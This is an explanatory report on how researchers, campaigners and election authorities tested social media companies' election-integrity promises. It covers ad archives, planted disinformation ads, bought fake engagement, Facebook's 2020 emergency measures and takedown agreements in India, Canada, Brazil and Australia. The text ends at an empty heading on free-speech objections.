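Facebook also paused political advertising in the US around the 2020 election. It refused new political ads in the last week of the campaign and all political ads from 4 November 2020 to 4 March 2021. After the election, 1,018 pages that had previously run only declared political ads placed 71,426 undeclared ads. The researchers did not read every ad, so they called them very likely political. Most are probably missing from the main count of missed ads, which includes only 10,940 from American political pages. The pause may even have made the archive less complete, because it gave buyers who wanted to keep advertising a reason not to declare their ads.

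### Planted ads

Le Pochat and colleagues studied whether Facebook recognised political ads. Campaigners have also tested whether platforms keep their promise to reject ads that contain lies about voting. In these tests, researchers write ads that plainly break the rules, for example by giving the wrong election date, and submit them without declaring them as political. They schedule the ads for a later date, wait for the platform's decision, and withdraw them before anyone sees them.

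Global Witness, a campaign group based in London, has run most of these tests. The group's *Appeal to the Meta Oversight Board on repeated failures by Meta* (2023) describes a test for Brazil in August 2022, in which it submitted ten ads in Portuguese to Facebook and Facebook approved them all. Ortutay (2022) reported in *Facebook misses misinformation in Brazilian election ads* that the group had placed the ads from Nairobi and London, with no disclaimer and no Brazilian payment method, so they should also have failed Facebook's checks on who may advertise.

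In October 2022, before the US midterms, Global Witness and Cybersecurity for Democracy submitted the same 20 ads, half in English and half in Spanish, to Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *TikTok and Facebook fail to detect election disinformation* reports the results. In 2024 Global Witness tested platforms before several more elections. Access Now's *YouTube approves disinformation ads in India ahead of general election* covers a test that Global Witness ran jointly with that digital rights group. RTÉ covered two tests in Ireland, in *TikTok approved election disinformation ads targeting Ireland* and, five months later, *TikTok approved Irish election disinformation ads*. Global Witness published the British results, and Ortutay's *Watchdog says TikTok approved ads with election misinformation* (2024) reports those from the US presidential campaign.

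| Election and date of test | Platform | Ads submitted | Ads approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, August 2022 | Facebook | 10 | 10 |
| Brazil, September 2022 | Facebook | 20 | 9 |
| Brazil, October 2022 | Facebook | 10 | 5 |
| US midterms, October 2022, first test | Facebook | 20 | 5 |
| US midterms, October 2022, second test | Facebook | 20 | 7 |
| US midterms, October 2022 | TikTok | 20 | 18 |
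| US midterms, October 2022 | YouTube | 20 | 0 |
| India, February and March 2024 | YouTube | 48 | 48 |
| EU elections in Ireland, June 2024 | TikTok | 16 | 16 |
| EU elections in Ireland, June 2024 | YouTube | 16 | 2 |
| EU elections in Ireland, June 2024 | X | 16 | 0 |
| UK general election, 2024 | TikTok | Set of 4 | 0 |
| UK general election, 2024 | YouTube | Set of 4 | 0 |
| US presidential election, October 2024 | TikTok | 8 | 4 |
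| US presidential election, October 2024 | Facebook | 8 | 1 |
| US presidential election, October 2024 | YouTube | 8 | 4, but none could run |
| Irish general election, November 2024 | TikTok | 28 | 11 |

In its September test in Brazil, the group submitted the original ten ads again, along with ten new ones. This time Facebook approved four of the original ads, and it approved five of the new ones. In October the group resubmitted the ten new ads. Facebook again approved five, but not the same five, so its review seems to have been inconsistent as well as weak.

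### The companies' replies

Meta answered that the tests used a very small sample that did not represent the number of political ads it reviews every day, and that it checks ads both before and after they go live. ThePrint's *YouTube okayed ads with polls disinfo, report finds* quotes a statement from Google about the test in India. Google said that none of the ads had run and that the testers had withdrawn them after an automated first step, before its other checks could take place. TikTok said its software had flagged all 16 ads it approved in Ireland, but a single moderator had then approved them by mistake and had since been retrained.

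YouTube's later checks may stop ads that its first review misses. In the 2022 American test, YouTube rejected half the ads within a day and the rest a few days later. In India the testers allowed one day because YouTube says it reviews most ads within one business day, so a longer wait might have led to more rejections. In 2024 YouTube approved four of the eight American ads but would not run any of them until the testers supplied more identification. They did not, so it is unknown whether the ads would have run.

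But a check that happens after publication may come too late. Access Now pointed out that YouTube can publish an ad within hours of receiving it, and the audit of Facebook found tens of thousands of ads that had finished running before the company acted. In the summer of 2022, NetLab, a research group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, searched Meta's archive of published ads for those about Brazil's electoral system and found that 27 of 160 attacked it. In August Meta announced a ban on ads that questioned the legitimacy of the election, but NetLab still found 14 such ads in the second half of that month.

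### How much a small test can show

The objection about sample size applies to some of these results but not others. A platform that approved half of all such ads would approve ten out of ten only about once in a thousand tests, so Facebook's first result in Brazil was not bad luck. But the same platform would reject four out of four about once in sixteen tests, so TikTok and YouTube rejecting all four ads in Britain is only weak evidence that they were doing well there.

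Facebook's apparent improvement in the US also rests on few ads. It approved 12 of 40 in 2022 and one of eight in 2024. Even if its approval rate had not changed, there was about a one-in-four chance that it would approve no more than one of the eight. However, the 2024 ads should have been harder to catch, because Global Witness had replaced some letters with numbers and symbols, a common trick for getting past automated filters. Facebook probably improved, but the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

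These calculations treat each ad as a separate trial, but the ads were often not independent. If TikTok's account is true, its 16 approvals in Ireland were one person's mistake. The 48 Indian ads were 16 texts, each in three languages. Global Witness says it cannot submit many more ads because that would require a large number of Facebook accounts, which Meta does not allow.

TikTok and YouTube received identical ads in the same weeks of 2022, and TikTok approved 18 of them while YouTube approved none. In the same period, YouTube approved all of a similar set of ads in Brazil. Before the Irish general election, TikTok approved three of 14 ads in English and eight of 14 in Irish, and its own report to the EU listed no moderators dedicated to Irish. These results suggest that enforcement depended heavily on the country and the language, as Le Pochat and colleagues also found for Facebook.

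The tests cannot measure how many false ads real advertisers place or how many voters see them. The testers deliberately chose crude lies, and Global Witness argues that subtler ones would be harder to catch. That is plausible, but many real advertisers, unlike the testers, also have long-standing accounts and something to lose if a platform suspends them.

### Bans on political ads

In 2019, TikTok and Twitter promised to refuse political ads altogether. Twitter's ban still allowed some issue ads, and in 2023 the company, by then under Elon Musk, began to accept political ads again, starting in the US. TikTok's ban covers even ads that mention an election only in passing.

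A company that bans political ads has no buyers to identify or records to keep, but it still has to recognise the ads, which Facebook did badly. TikTok had the same trouble. A week before Ireland's European and local elections of June 2024, the transparency campaigner Liz Carolan searched TikTok's general ad library for words such as "election" and "vote". According to *TikTok's Struggle with Political Advertising* (2024), published by FuJo, a research institute at Dublin City University, she found ads from candidates of several parties and from many independents. TikTok said that it had removed them, but Carolan could still find others.

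Global Witness also let one harmless ad run on TikTok to see whether later checks would stop it. The ad read "It's an Election Year" and received 12,000 views in its first hour. It cost £10, according to NDTV's *TikTok Fails 'Disinformation Test' Ahead Of European Union Polls*. In November the group submitted two more ads, one in English and one in Irish, that gave the correct date of the Irish general election. TikTok approved both, according to Silicon Republic's *TikTok fails to stop political disinformation in Ireland*. One or two ads prove little on their own, but these are direct evidence against the claim that TikTok's later checks would have caught the rest.

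A failed ban on political ads leaves the public with less information than an incomplete archive would. A platform that bans political ads has no separate archive for them, so it publishes nothing about who paid for the ones that get through, or how much. FuJo notes that TikTok also does not say which of the ads it removes were political, or how many people had seen them.

Meta and Google announced that they would stop selling political ads in the EU when a new EU political ad law took effect in October 2025. Michael Sirivianos and Andreas Andreou, two academics in Cyprus, then used machine learning to search the ad libraries of Meta, Google and TikTok for the names of parties and candidates in Cyprus's 2026 parliamentary election. According to Tech Policy Press's *EU political ad rules leave elections open to foreign manipulation*, they found that the platforms were still selling election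 ads. They could not get the data they needed from X. A search for names finds only ads that mention a candidate or party, which should be the easiest for a platform to catch.

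## Fake accounts and false posts

The Internet Research Agency had relied less on ads than on ordinary posts from fake accounts. The companies later promised to remove networks of fake accounts and act against false stories, and Facebook also promised to stop recommending political groups. No public archive holds the posts a platform has removed or records which groups it recommended to whom, so outsiders have had to check these promises in other ways.

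### How a company removes a network

Facebook's name for a deceptive network is "coordinated inauthentic behavior", meaning accounts and pages that work together to mislead others about who they are and what they are doing. The rule concerns the deception, so a network can lose all its accounts even if its posts are true. A removal typically goes like this:

1. Investigators get a lead, such as an odd cluster of accounts or a tip from a government, a researcher or another company.
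2. They look for other accounts run by the same people, using records that the public cannot see, such as login locations, devices and payments.
3. They decide whether the accounts are hiding who runs them.
4. The company removes all the accounts at about the same time, so that the operators cannot simply move to the ones that remain.
5. It announces the removal, often with the country of origin and the number of accounts.

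Facebook removed covert networks around the 2020 US election and announced the removals. Its vice president for integrity counted at least 16 networks aimed at the United States: five from Russia, five from Iran, one from China and five from the US itself (Rosen, 2021, *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*). TikTok also publishes detailed reports on the covert operations it removes.

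Outsiders cannot tell whether those 16 networks were most of the total or a small part of it, because only the company can search its login and device records. Even the company's own estimate of how many it missed would leave out networks that nobody has thought to look for.

Companies do make such estimates for other material. Some of Facebook's appear in internal documents quoted in *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), a draft by staff of the House committee that investigated the attack of 6 January 2021, when supporters of Donald Trump stormed the Capitol to stop Congress confirming his defeat. In a September 2020 email, a Facebook employee wrote that when software acted automatically on hate speech, it was right about 95 percent of the time but caught only about 1 percent of the hate speech on the site.

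The same documents show that Facebook had prepared mainly for foreign networks. In early 2020, its staff rated the risk from domestic networks "very high" because the company was doing nothing about it.

### What researchers could buy

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, gets around the missing total by buying fake activity itself. Its researchers publish posts, buy a known number of fake likes, comments, views and followers from commercial sellers, and count how many the platform removes.

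NATO StratCom COE's *How Social Media Companies Are Failing to Combat Inauthentic Behaviour Online* describes the first experiment, in 2019, in which researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts to the platforms. Three weeks later, more than 95 percent of those accounts were still online. The researchers judged that over 90 percent of the bought engagement was commercial, but they also found it on 721 political pages and 52 official government pages. NATO StratCom COE (2023) reported that no platform had improved in the 2022 round compared with the year before.

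For the latest edition, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) ran the experiment between September and November 2025. They set up 28 fake accounts on seven platforms, published 126 posts and bought about 99,000 likes, comments, shares and views, which came from 30,011 accounts. They report a cost of €252 but give the same total for a separate test with ads, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. Either way, the service was cheap, and €10 would have bought 156,000 views on X.

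The table covers the five platforms in the experiment whose owners made election pledges. The yearly columns show the share of bought engagement still online after four weeks, and the last column shows the share of the fake accounts that were gone after five weeks.

| Platform | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | Accounts removed, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 97% | 99% | 99% | 93% | 79% | 39% |
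| Instagram | 92% | 96% | 100% | 99% | 84% | 22% |
| TikTok | 100% | 85% | 97% | 100% | 68% or 83% | 4% |
| X (Twitter) | 74% | 83% | 82% | 62% | 43% | 82% |
| YouTube | 97% | 92% | 90% | 79% | 56% | 55% |

NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2024) found that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok left more than 90 percent of the fake engagement in its tests in place. The researchers ran the 2024 round in August and September, half a year after the companies had signed the AI Elections Accord and shortly before the US presidential election.

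Platforms removed an average of 50 percent of the fake accounts in 2025, up from 13 percent in 2024. The 2025 average includes VKontakte, a Russian network that removed 96 percent of the accounts but left most of their likes and comments in place. The average for the five platforms in the table is 40 percent.

No platform removed more than a quarter of the fake accounts that the researchers reported, and X removed 2.5 percent. TikTok was the only company to discuss the results with the researchers. It removed the fake activity from the sample of posts they showed it but left it on the others.

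The researchers bought engagement only for non-political posts, to avoid interfering in politics themselves, so the experiments do not directly test the companies' election work. Commercial sellers also work differently from a state agency whose staff write posts by hand, and a company that misses fake likes could still be good at finding state agents. But commercial and political manipulation overlap. In 2019, four in five accounts used for manipulation on Facebook had also engaged with political content, and in 2025 some of the accounts promoted Indian politicians, Russian nationalism and the strength of China's armed forces.

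### Fact-checkers and strikes

In December 2016, Facebook announced a programme under which it paid outside organisations to check posts. By 2020, Facebook was labelling posts that fact-checkers rated as false or altered and showing them to fewer people. Its software looked for copies and treated them the same way. Each such rating also counted as a strike against the page or group that had published the post. A page with two strikes in 90 days, or a group with three, lost visibility for everything it posted afterwards. Meta has since ended the programme in the United States.

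The strikes mattered most for pages and groups because these can reach millions of people at once. That left a gap for misinformation shared by individuals. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) examined this gap with data from Meta, following roughly a billion posts that American adults had shared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. Most posts that spread widely did so through pages with many followers. Misinformation spread more slowly, through long chains of friends sharing with friends, but still reached millions. A small number of very active users started much of it. The paper suggests that the strike policy was probably the reason, since it discouraged pages but did little about individuals.

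Facebook also exempted serving politicians' posts from fact-checking. According to Dmitry Borodaenko, a former Facebook data scientist whom the committee's staff interviewed, the company also kept a list of political accounts that were shielded from strikes. He found a document recording more than 30 cases in which the public policy team, which handles relations with governments, had removed a strike. Nearly all the accounts on the list were right of centre. The staff draft relies mostly on Borodaenko for this, but it also quotes a November 2020 message in which Joel Kaplan, the head of global policy, warned that applying the ordinary rules to Trump after he left office would massively cut his reach and cause "tremendous difficulties".

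Facebook did enforce its promise to protect voting. By Rosen's count, it removed more than 265,000 posts in the US for breaking its rules on voter interference between March 2020 and election day. But it had no rule against the main falsehood of that election, the claim that the whole election had been stolen. YouTube did not ban claims of widespread fraud until 9 December, and did not apply the ban to older videos. Brian Fishman, who ran Facebook's policy on dangerous organisations, told the committee's staff that a ban would have been impossible without silencing a huge part of the political right, including publishers and elected politicians. Conservatives were already accusing the platforms of censorship.

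### What labels did

Few figures show what the labels achieved, and the most detailed come from Twitter's own answers to the committee. Between 27 October and 7 November 2020, Twitter covered 456 prominent tweets with a warning that users had to click through to read the text. About half of all views of those tweets came after the warning was added. During election week, when Twitter had the most staff on the work, that share was more than 80 percent. Twitter estimated that the warnings prevented over 304 million views. It stopped using them once news organisations had called the election for Joe Biden.

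Twitter continued to put milder labels under tweets, with a link to reliable information. Trump received 102 of them between 8 November and 6 January. The median label took nearly two and a half hours to appear, and only 3 to 5 percent of people who saw one clicked the link. Showing labelled tweets and hashtags to fewer people seems to have had more effect. Twitter estimated that this cut their views by 40 percent in election week and by about 80 percent by mid-December.

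According to an internal Facebook slide from 2020, the penalty for repeat offenders cut views of misinformation in groups, particularly political ones, by roughly 42 percent, while misinformation's share of all views in groups stayed flat. If both are true, views of other posts in groups also fell, either because the penalty reduced the groups' reach in general or because people were using groups less.

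These figures count views and clicks but do not measure whether a label changed anyone's mind about a claim. No outsider could repeat the calculations.

### Recommendations of political groups

Facebook recommends groups, which are forums on the site, for users to join. In October 2020 Mark Zuckerberg told Congress under oath that Facebook had stopped recommending groups about politics or social issues. The company had good reason to stop. According to the committee staff's draft, 14.6 percent of the views of its political group recommendations were for groups that it later removed for breaking its rules, compared with 0.8 percent for recommendations of other groups.

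But it also had reason to doubt it could keep the promise. In some internal tests that September, its software had failed to recognise as many as 35 percent of political groups. On 2 September a data scientist, referring to earlier assurances, had told senior managers, "We are breaking and will continue to break our recent promises about recommendations."

The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, tested the statement with a panel of more than 1,900 American Facebook users. It paid them to use a browser that sent The Markup a copy of what Facebook showed them, including suggested groups. For *Facebook Said It Would Stop Pushing Users to Join Partisan Political Groups* (2021), its journalists took the 100 groups that Facebook had recommended to the most panelists in December 2020 and judged each by its name, description, rules and, where they could get in, recent posts.

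Twelve of the 100 groups Facebook recommended most often to the panelists were political. Among the 508 panelists who had voted for Trump, nearly a quarter of the top 100 and half of the top ten were political. Facebook had suggested one group, "Candace Owens for POTUS, 2024", to 19 percent of these Trump voters. The group's administrator posted an event called "#StormTheCapitol" there on 30 December. Facebook kept recommending political groups in January, even after it promised again on the 11th to stop.

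The panel was older, whiter and better educated than the US population and included too few Trump voters, so its percentages do not describe American users as a whole. But Facebook had promised not to recommend any such groups, and a small panel is enough to show that it did.

The Markup's *Leaked Facebook Documents Reveal How Company Failed on Election Promise* (2021) describes two causes of the failure, based on internal documents published that autumn. Facebook updated its list of political groups continuously, but the systems that recommended groups sometimes used a copy that was a day or two old. The list also depended on what people had posted or viewed in a group over the previous seven days, so a group that went quiet on politics for a week could be recommended again. About 12 percent of the list changed in this way, which accounted for almost 90 percent of the views of political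 recommendations that Facebook counted. According to the committee's draft, however, which cites other documents, groups stayed on the list "for life" under at least one definition. Facebook may have used different definitions in different systems or at different times, and it did not tell the public what counted as a political group.

In late January 2021 Zuckerberg made permanent Facebook's policy of not recommending political groups, and the company then came much closer to keeping its promise. The Markup's *After Repeatedly Promising Not to, Facebook Keeps Recommending Political Groups* (2021) reported that only one of the top 100 groups recommended to its panel between February and June was political. Just under a third of the 2,315 panelists still received at least one suggestion for a political group. Facebook replied that political groups made up only 0.2 percent of the groups it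 had recommended to the panel, and that it had suggested most of them to one person each.

### The emergency measures of 2020

Ending recommendations of political groups was one of 63 emergency measures that Facebook prepared for the 2020 election and called "break the glass" measures. Most made posts or groups spread more slowly and removed nothing. For example, if the software judged a post 10 percent likely to be hate speech, Facebook showed it 10 percent lower. The committee's draft gives dates for some of them:

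| Measure | On | Off | On again | Off again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the spread of links to unfamiliar websites | 9 October | 10 December | | |
| Limit each user to 100 group invitations a day | Mid-October | 16 December | After 6 January | Later in 2021 |
| Stop recommending political groups | 20 October | Stayed on | | |
| Demote posts in proportion to the predicted risk of inciting violence | 26 October | 3 December | After 6 January | 25 January |
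| Demote posts containing certain claims of voter fraud | 5 November | 30 November | 6 January, for new claims | 30 January |
| Demote users who repeatedly shared debunked stories | 5 November | 3 December | 14 January | 29 January |
| Favour reliable news publishers | 7 November | 10 December | 13 January | 16 February |

Several of the strongest measures were off in the weeks before the attack on the Capitol. The committee's staff counted at least 34 of the 63 measures that Facebook had withdrawn, but an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) put the number at up to 22. That figure came from an internal spreadsheet about the measures Facebook used on 6 January, which may be a shorter list. Another Inquirer article (2021) dated the withdrawal to after 6 November, but none of the measures that the staff dated was turned off before 30 November.

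Rosen wrote that Facebook had turned some measures off gradually as warning signs, such as spikes in reported posts, returned to normal, and had kept many in place until the inauguration. The internal documents partly support this, showing that the company's measure of violent posts had fallen to its pre-election level by early December. But they also show that Facebook switched off three measures early by mistake, including a freeze on comments in groups with a lot of hateful or violent speech, and chose not to restore them because the lapse was "not likely to be obvious". It also turned down a senator's request to keep the protections until Georgia's Senate runoff on 5 January, on the grounds that they were meant for national events.

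The motive is also disputed. The invitation limit slowed the growth of groups, and in February 2021 the company's growth team "urgently" asked for an end to all such limits. The committee's staff thought commercial pressure mattered less than fear of angering Republican politicians. Rosen called it "absurd" to blame the attack on how Facebook handled one part of its election work.

Meanwhile the Stop the Steal movement, which claimed that Biden had won by fraud, was growing in Facebook groups. The first group gathered more than 360,000 members in under a day before Facebook removed it. Facebook acted against 43 of the 321 groups that appeared by the end of November. Thirty percent of the invitations came from 0.3 percent of members, some of whom used several accounts to get round the limits. But many of the organisers used their real names, so the rules on coordinated fake accounts did not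 apply to them. Facebook's own review, quoted by Fortune (2021), concluded that the company had missed the harm done by the wider network because it looked at individual violations. In 2021 Facebook added a rule for networks of real people who work together to break its policies.

### Whether the emergency measures worked

Facebook's assessment of the invitation limit found that it reduced the number of people joining groups by 3 to 5 percent, with no statistically significant effect on the harms the company cared most about. The assessment also reported that the limit had stopped 400 people from sending more invitations to the first Stop the Steal group on 4 November alone. An average over all groups could easily hide an effect on a few dangerous ones.

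Looking at the measures as a whole, González-Bailón and colleagues found that misinformation spread far less and reached far fewer people in the periods when Facebook moderated most heavily, around the election and after 6 January. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used separate data on news links in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* and found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 percent after election day.

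Bagchi and colleagues were disputing a well-known experiment, published by Guess and others in *Science* in 2023, in which some users saw posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by Facebook's software. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, when the emergency measures had changed Facebook's news feed. Users who kept Facebook's ordering saw 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content, but part of that difference may be due to the emergency measures, so the result may overstate how well the ordinary feed protects people from misinformation.

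The 24 percent fall lasted until 8 March 2021, including the weeks in December and early January when the preference for reliable publishers was off, so that measure cannot explain all of it. More election rumours may also have been circulating, in which case the measures achieved more than the figure suggests. To separate these effects, researchers would need to know what Facebook changed and when. González-Bailón and her academic colleagues asked Meta for more details of the measures but did not get them.

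## Agreements with governments and election authorities

An election authority can partly check whether a company keeps a pledge made to it, because the authority knows which posts it reported and can see whether they came down. Everyone else depends on what the authority or the company chooses to publish.

Several of these agreements rely on a reporting channel, a private route by which officials tell a platform about posts they object to. It usually works like this:

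1. Officials find a post, or a member of the public complains to them about one.
2. The authority checks the complaint and sends it to a named contact at the platform.
3. The platform decides what to do. If the message is a request, the platform applies its own rules. If it is a legal order, the platform must obey it or challenge it.
4. The platform removes the post, hides it in that country, labels it or leaves it up.
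5. The authority or the platform may publish a count.

A request can be hard to distinguish from an order, because the official who sends it may also have the power to fine the company or propose a law against it.

### India's three hours

Indian law bans the display of election material on television and similar media in the 48 hours before polls close, known as the silence period. In the *Voluntary Code of Ethics* (Press Information Bureau, 2019), platforms promised that legal orders about the silence period would be "acknowledged and/or processed within 3 hours" and that they would act on other orders "expeditiously". Because of the "and/or", a platform could keep the first promise by acknowledging an order within three hours and removing the post two days later, after people had voted.

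The three hours also start late because a report must first pass through several offices. According to the training slides in the Election Commission of India's *Social Media & Fakes News* (2024), district monitors report a post to the state's election office, which passes it to the commission, and only the commission may contact the platform. Each request must name the rule the post broke, and clips in regional languages need an English transcript. In 2019, when requests reportedly went through the platforms' trade association, a critic quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *India's Election Commission wrestles with fake information* called the process "ludicrously slow".

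The commission did publish a count. During the 2019 election, platforms acted on 909 cases that it had reported. Scroll.in's *EC says social media took down 909 posts* gives the split: 650 on Facebook, 220 on Twitter, 31 on ShareChat, five on YouTube and three on WhatsApp. The article also breaks the posts down by type and seems to apply most of that breakdown to all 909. But the types add up to exactly 650, so they almost certainly describe Facebook alone:

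| Type of post removed from Facebook | Number |
|---|---|
| Political posts in the silence period | 482 |
| Political ads in the silence period | 73 |
| Misinformation for voters | 43 |
| Breaches of decency | 28 |
| Exit polls | 11 |
| Hate speech | 11 |
| Breaches of the Model Code of Conduct | 2 |

Eighty-five percent of the Facebook removals concerned the timing of a post, and only 43 removals concerned false information for voters. The commission did not publish how many reports the platforms rejected or how long each removal took, so outsiders cannot tell whether the platforms met the three-hour limit.

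Other figures suggest that the channel caught a small part of the problem. The Signal's *The hits and misses of Facebook* cites a HuffPost investigation that counted 2,235 ads, worth about 15.9 million rupees, that ran during the silence period in the first four of the election's seven phases. Facebook took down only the 73 ads that the commission flagged over the whole election. The article also reports, citing an internal Facebook memo, that the company removed more than 65,000 posts aimed at discouraging people from voting, a hundred times as many as it removed at the commission's request.

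### How India came to have a voluntary code

The Election Commission of India attributed the code to its own persuasion. According to Facebook's internal memo, which the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed, more of the credit belonged to the company. According to The Intersection's *How Facebook jumped without a hoop*, the company's goals for the election included preventing "any bad regulation or law for social media on election integrity".

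A committee of the commission had considered requiring platforms to block all political ads during the silence period. Facebook strongly opposed this, partly through the trade association, which argued that a block would force platforms to monitor everything their users posted. The committee's early draft also asked platforms to label political content and tell users about the silence period. Market.us Scoop's *How Facebook lobbied the Election Commission ahead of the 2019 elections*, a repost of an article by the Indian news site MediaNama, reports that none of these three measures appeared in the committee's final recommendations.

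The commission secured faster removal of posts than Facebook had wanted. The company had sought up to 72 hours to remove a post, according to several people who spoke to The Intersection. The commission also had a practical reason to accept a code, because Parliament could not have amended the election law before the vote.

The code then helped the companies in court. In October 2018, a lawyer had asked the Bombay High Court to order a ban on paid political content during the silence period. On 15 March 2019, the commission told the court that it would issue directions. The trade association released the code five days later, and on 29 March the commission asked the court to treat its press note about the code as the promised direction. The court agreed, and Facebook credited the code in its memo with helping it avoid an "onerous and prescriptive" order.

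### What happened to the code afterwards

In September 2019 the trade association agreed to apply the code to all future elections. After that, the public learned less about how it worked. In 2024 a citizen, Ashlesh Biradar, used India's freedom-of-information law to ask how many removal orders the commission had sent since January 2023. *Ashlesh Biradar vs Election Commission Of India* (Samariya, 2025) records that the commission had sent 23 orders to X by 19 April 2024. A companion ruling by Samariya gives 21 for Facebook. These figures can't be compared with the 2019 figure of 909, because one order may cover several posts.

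Biradar also asked for copies of the orders and for the law that authorized them. The commission did not supply the copies, and it cited the voluntary code as the legal basis. It had no information on whether the people who wrote the posts had received a hearing or could appeal, and said it sent its orders only to the platforms. Heeralal Samariya, India's chief information commissioner, found these answers sufficient.

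The public can follow one case in detail because X published the orders. On 2 and 3 April 2024 the commission told X to remove four posts by politicians and parties. On 10 April, with the posts still up, it warned that X would be violating the voluntary code if it failed to act, according to National Herald's *ECI orders X to take down select posts* (2024). X announced on 16 April that it had hidden them in India for the rest of the election. The three-hour limit did not apply because the commission had invoked the Model Code of Conduct, which bars attacks on opponents' private lives and unverified allegations. But the voluntary code still called for X to act "expeditiously", and a week or more seems too slow to meet that standard.

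In February 2026 the Indian government made the three-hour deadline legally binding. Platforms must now remove unlawful content within three hours of a government or court order, down from 36 hours (ThePrint, *36-hr takedown window cut to 3 hrs*, 2026). That April the commission announced that officials had acted on more than 11,000 posts or links during five state and territorial elections (Election Commission of India, *General Elections and bye-elections 2026*, 2026). The total combines removals with police complaints, clarifications and rebuttals, so it is even less useful than the 909 figure for judging the platforms.

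### Canada's declaration

In the Government of Canada's *Canada Declaration on Electoral Integrity Online*, platforms promise to "intensify efforts" against disinformation, to use their "best efforts" to be open about political ads and to "work to remove" fake accounts. The government promises to give them clear points of contact. The declaration has no response time, target or deadline.

Google and Twitter had not signed Canada's declaration on electoral integrity when the government released it on 27 May 2019, according to CFJC Today's *Some tech giants sign onto Canada's declaration on electoral integrity* (2019). Google had joined by the time CFJC Today updated the story two days later, and Twitter joined afterwards. Experts quoted in the story thought the declaration dealt with symptoms and left alone the business model that rewarded the content it targeted.

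The Government of Canada (2021) made the declaration a standing commitment, no longer tied to one election. The new version also asked platforms to disclose publicly what they had done to carry it out, but let each company decide what to disclose. In September 2024, more than a year after Twitter was renamed X, the government's page still listed the company as Twitter and cited its civic integrity policy as its contribution.

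Canadian law had a much clearer effect. The Elections Modernization Act, passed in December 2018, required large platforms that sold political ads to keep a public registry of them. In March 2019, Google announced that it would refuse political ads in Canada before that year's federal election. It said a constantly updated registry would be too hard to build because its automated auctions choose an ad as a page loads. Facebook built a registry. The legal duty was precise, and outsiders could check how both companies had responded.

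### Brazil's memoranda and the turn to orders

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) runs elections and judges disputes about them. It signed agreements with platforms for the 2020, 2022 and 2024 elections. *Integridade da Informação nas Eleições e Plataformas Digitais* (2026), a study by the Brazilian teaching and research institute IDP, compares these agreements. Eight services had joined by February 2022, according to Global Government Forum's *Social media platforms pledge to combat fake news ahead of Brazil election*.

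The memorandum with Facebook, which the TSE (2022) published in full, is quite specific about education. Facebook agreed to label election posts with a link to the court's website and to hold nine seminars for court staff. On disinformation, it promised only to make efforts to create a channel through which the court could report posts, and the memorandum described this channel as non-binding. By August 2022 the channel was open, and Meta (2022) said that it reviewed each report it received. The agreement ended on 31 December 2022, and under its terms Facebook would face no liability or penalty for breaking it.

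Telegram, which had not responded to the court's earlier attempts to arrange a meeting, signed in May. Its memorandum (TSE, 2022) gave the company 15 days to open a reporting channel, but described the reports as "merely informative" and let Telegram alone decide whether a post broke its rules. Neither text required anyone to publish how many reports the court sent or what happened to them. According to Brasil de Fato (2022), the investigative news organisation Agência Pública reviewed the platforms' plans that year and found mainly official information channels and ways to identify candidates' accounts.

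On 20 October 2022, ten days before the presidential runoff, Brazil's electoral court stopped relying on cooperation and passed a resolution that let it order platforms to remove posts. The resolution covered posts that the court judged to be false or badly distorted and to threaten the integrity of the election. A platform that had not obeyed within two hours of receiving an order would pay between 100,000 and 150,000 reais, then roughly $20,000 to $30,000, for every further hour, according to a court filing published by the legal news site ConJur. Near election day the limit fell to one hour, and the court's president, Alexandre de Moraes, could extend an order to identical copies without a new request, Brasil de Fato reported. Moraes defended the resolution as a way to speed up removals. Reports of disinformation passed to platforms had risen by 1,671 percent that year, according to Congresso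 em Foco.

The prosecutor general challenged the resolution as unconstitutional, but a Supreme Court justice declined to suspend it. In the decision, reproduced by the MPF (the federal prosecution service), the justice reasoned that judges should defer to the electoral court days before a runoff and leave it some room to experiment.

The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024) put lasting duties on platforms. Under a clause quoted by Itabira Online, a local news site, platforms now share legal responsibility if they fail to immediately take down certain kinds of content during the election period. The court kept signing memoranda that year, but as a supplement to the binding rules.

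### Australia and the Netherlands

The Australian code of February 2021 covers disinformation in general, and no election authority is a party to it. Its signatories publish yearly reports. The Australian Communications and Media Authority, the media regulator, reviewed the first set in 2021 and found too little consistent Australian data to show how well the companies' measures worked. It also criticised the code for counting a threat as harm only if it was both serious and imminent, since false claims can erode trust slowly. The regulator asked for legal powers to demand information from platforms.

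DIGI, which runs the code, later dropped the word "imminent". It also set up a complaints committee. In November 2023 the committee removed X as a signatory, a rare penalty under a voluntary code, because X had left users without a way to report election misinformation before that October's referendum on an Indigenous advisory body. A campaign group was able to notice the problem and complain because anyone with an account could see that the reporting option was gone.

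The Dutch code from the same month covered only advertising, so outsiders could check part of it in the ad archives, though the Facebook audit found gaps in this data.

### Which promises had a number

| Agreement | Number or deadline | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| India, 2019 | Three hours to acknowledge or process silence-period orders | Total removals, without times or refusals |
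| Canada, 2019 and 2021 | None | Whatever each company disclosed |
| Brazil and Facebook, January 2022 | Nine seminars; expiry on 31 December | The election label, but not the handling of reports |
| Brazil and Telegram, May 2022 | 15 days to open a channel | The court's own Telegram channel, but not the handling of reports |
| Brazil's binding resolution, October 2022 | Two hours, or one near the vote, then hourly fines | Court decisions with reasons |
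| Australia, 2021 | A report every year | The reports, with little comparable data |

India's three-hour limit would have been easy to check if the commission had released the time it sent each of its 909 reports and the time the post came down. The commission had the sending times and could have recorded the removal times.

Brazil's 2022 resolution sets a fine that grows by the hour, so a court must establish when a platform received a removal order and when it complied before it can collect the money. This makes compliance easier to check than under any of the voluntary agreements, although the resolution is also much more coercive.

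### The free-speech objection

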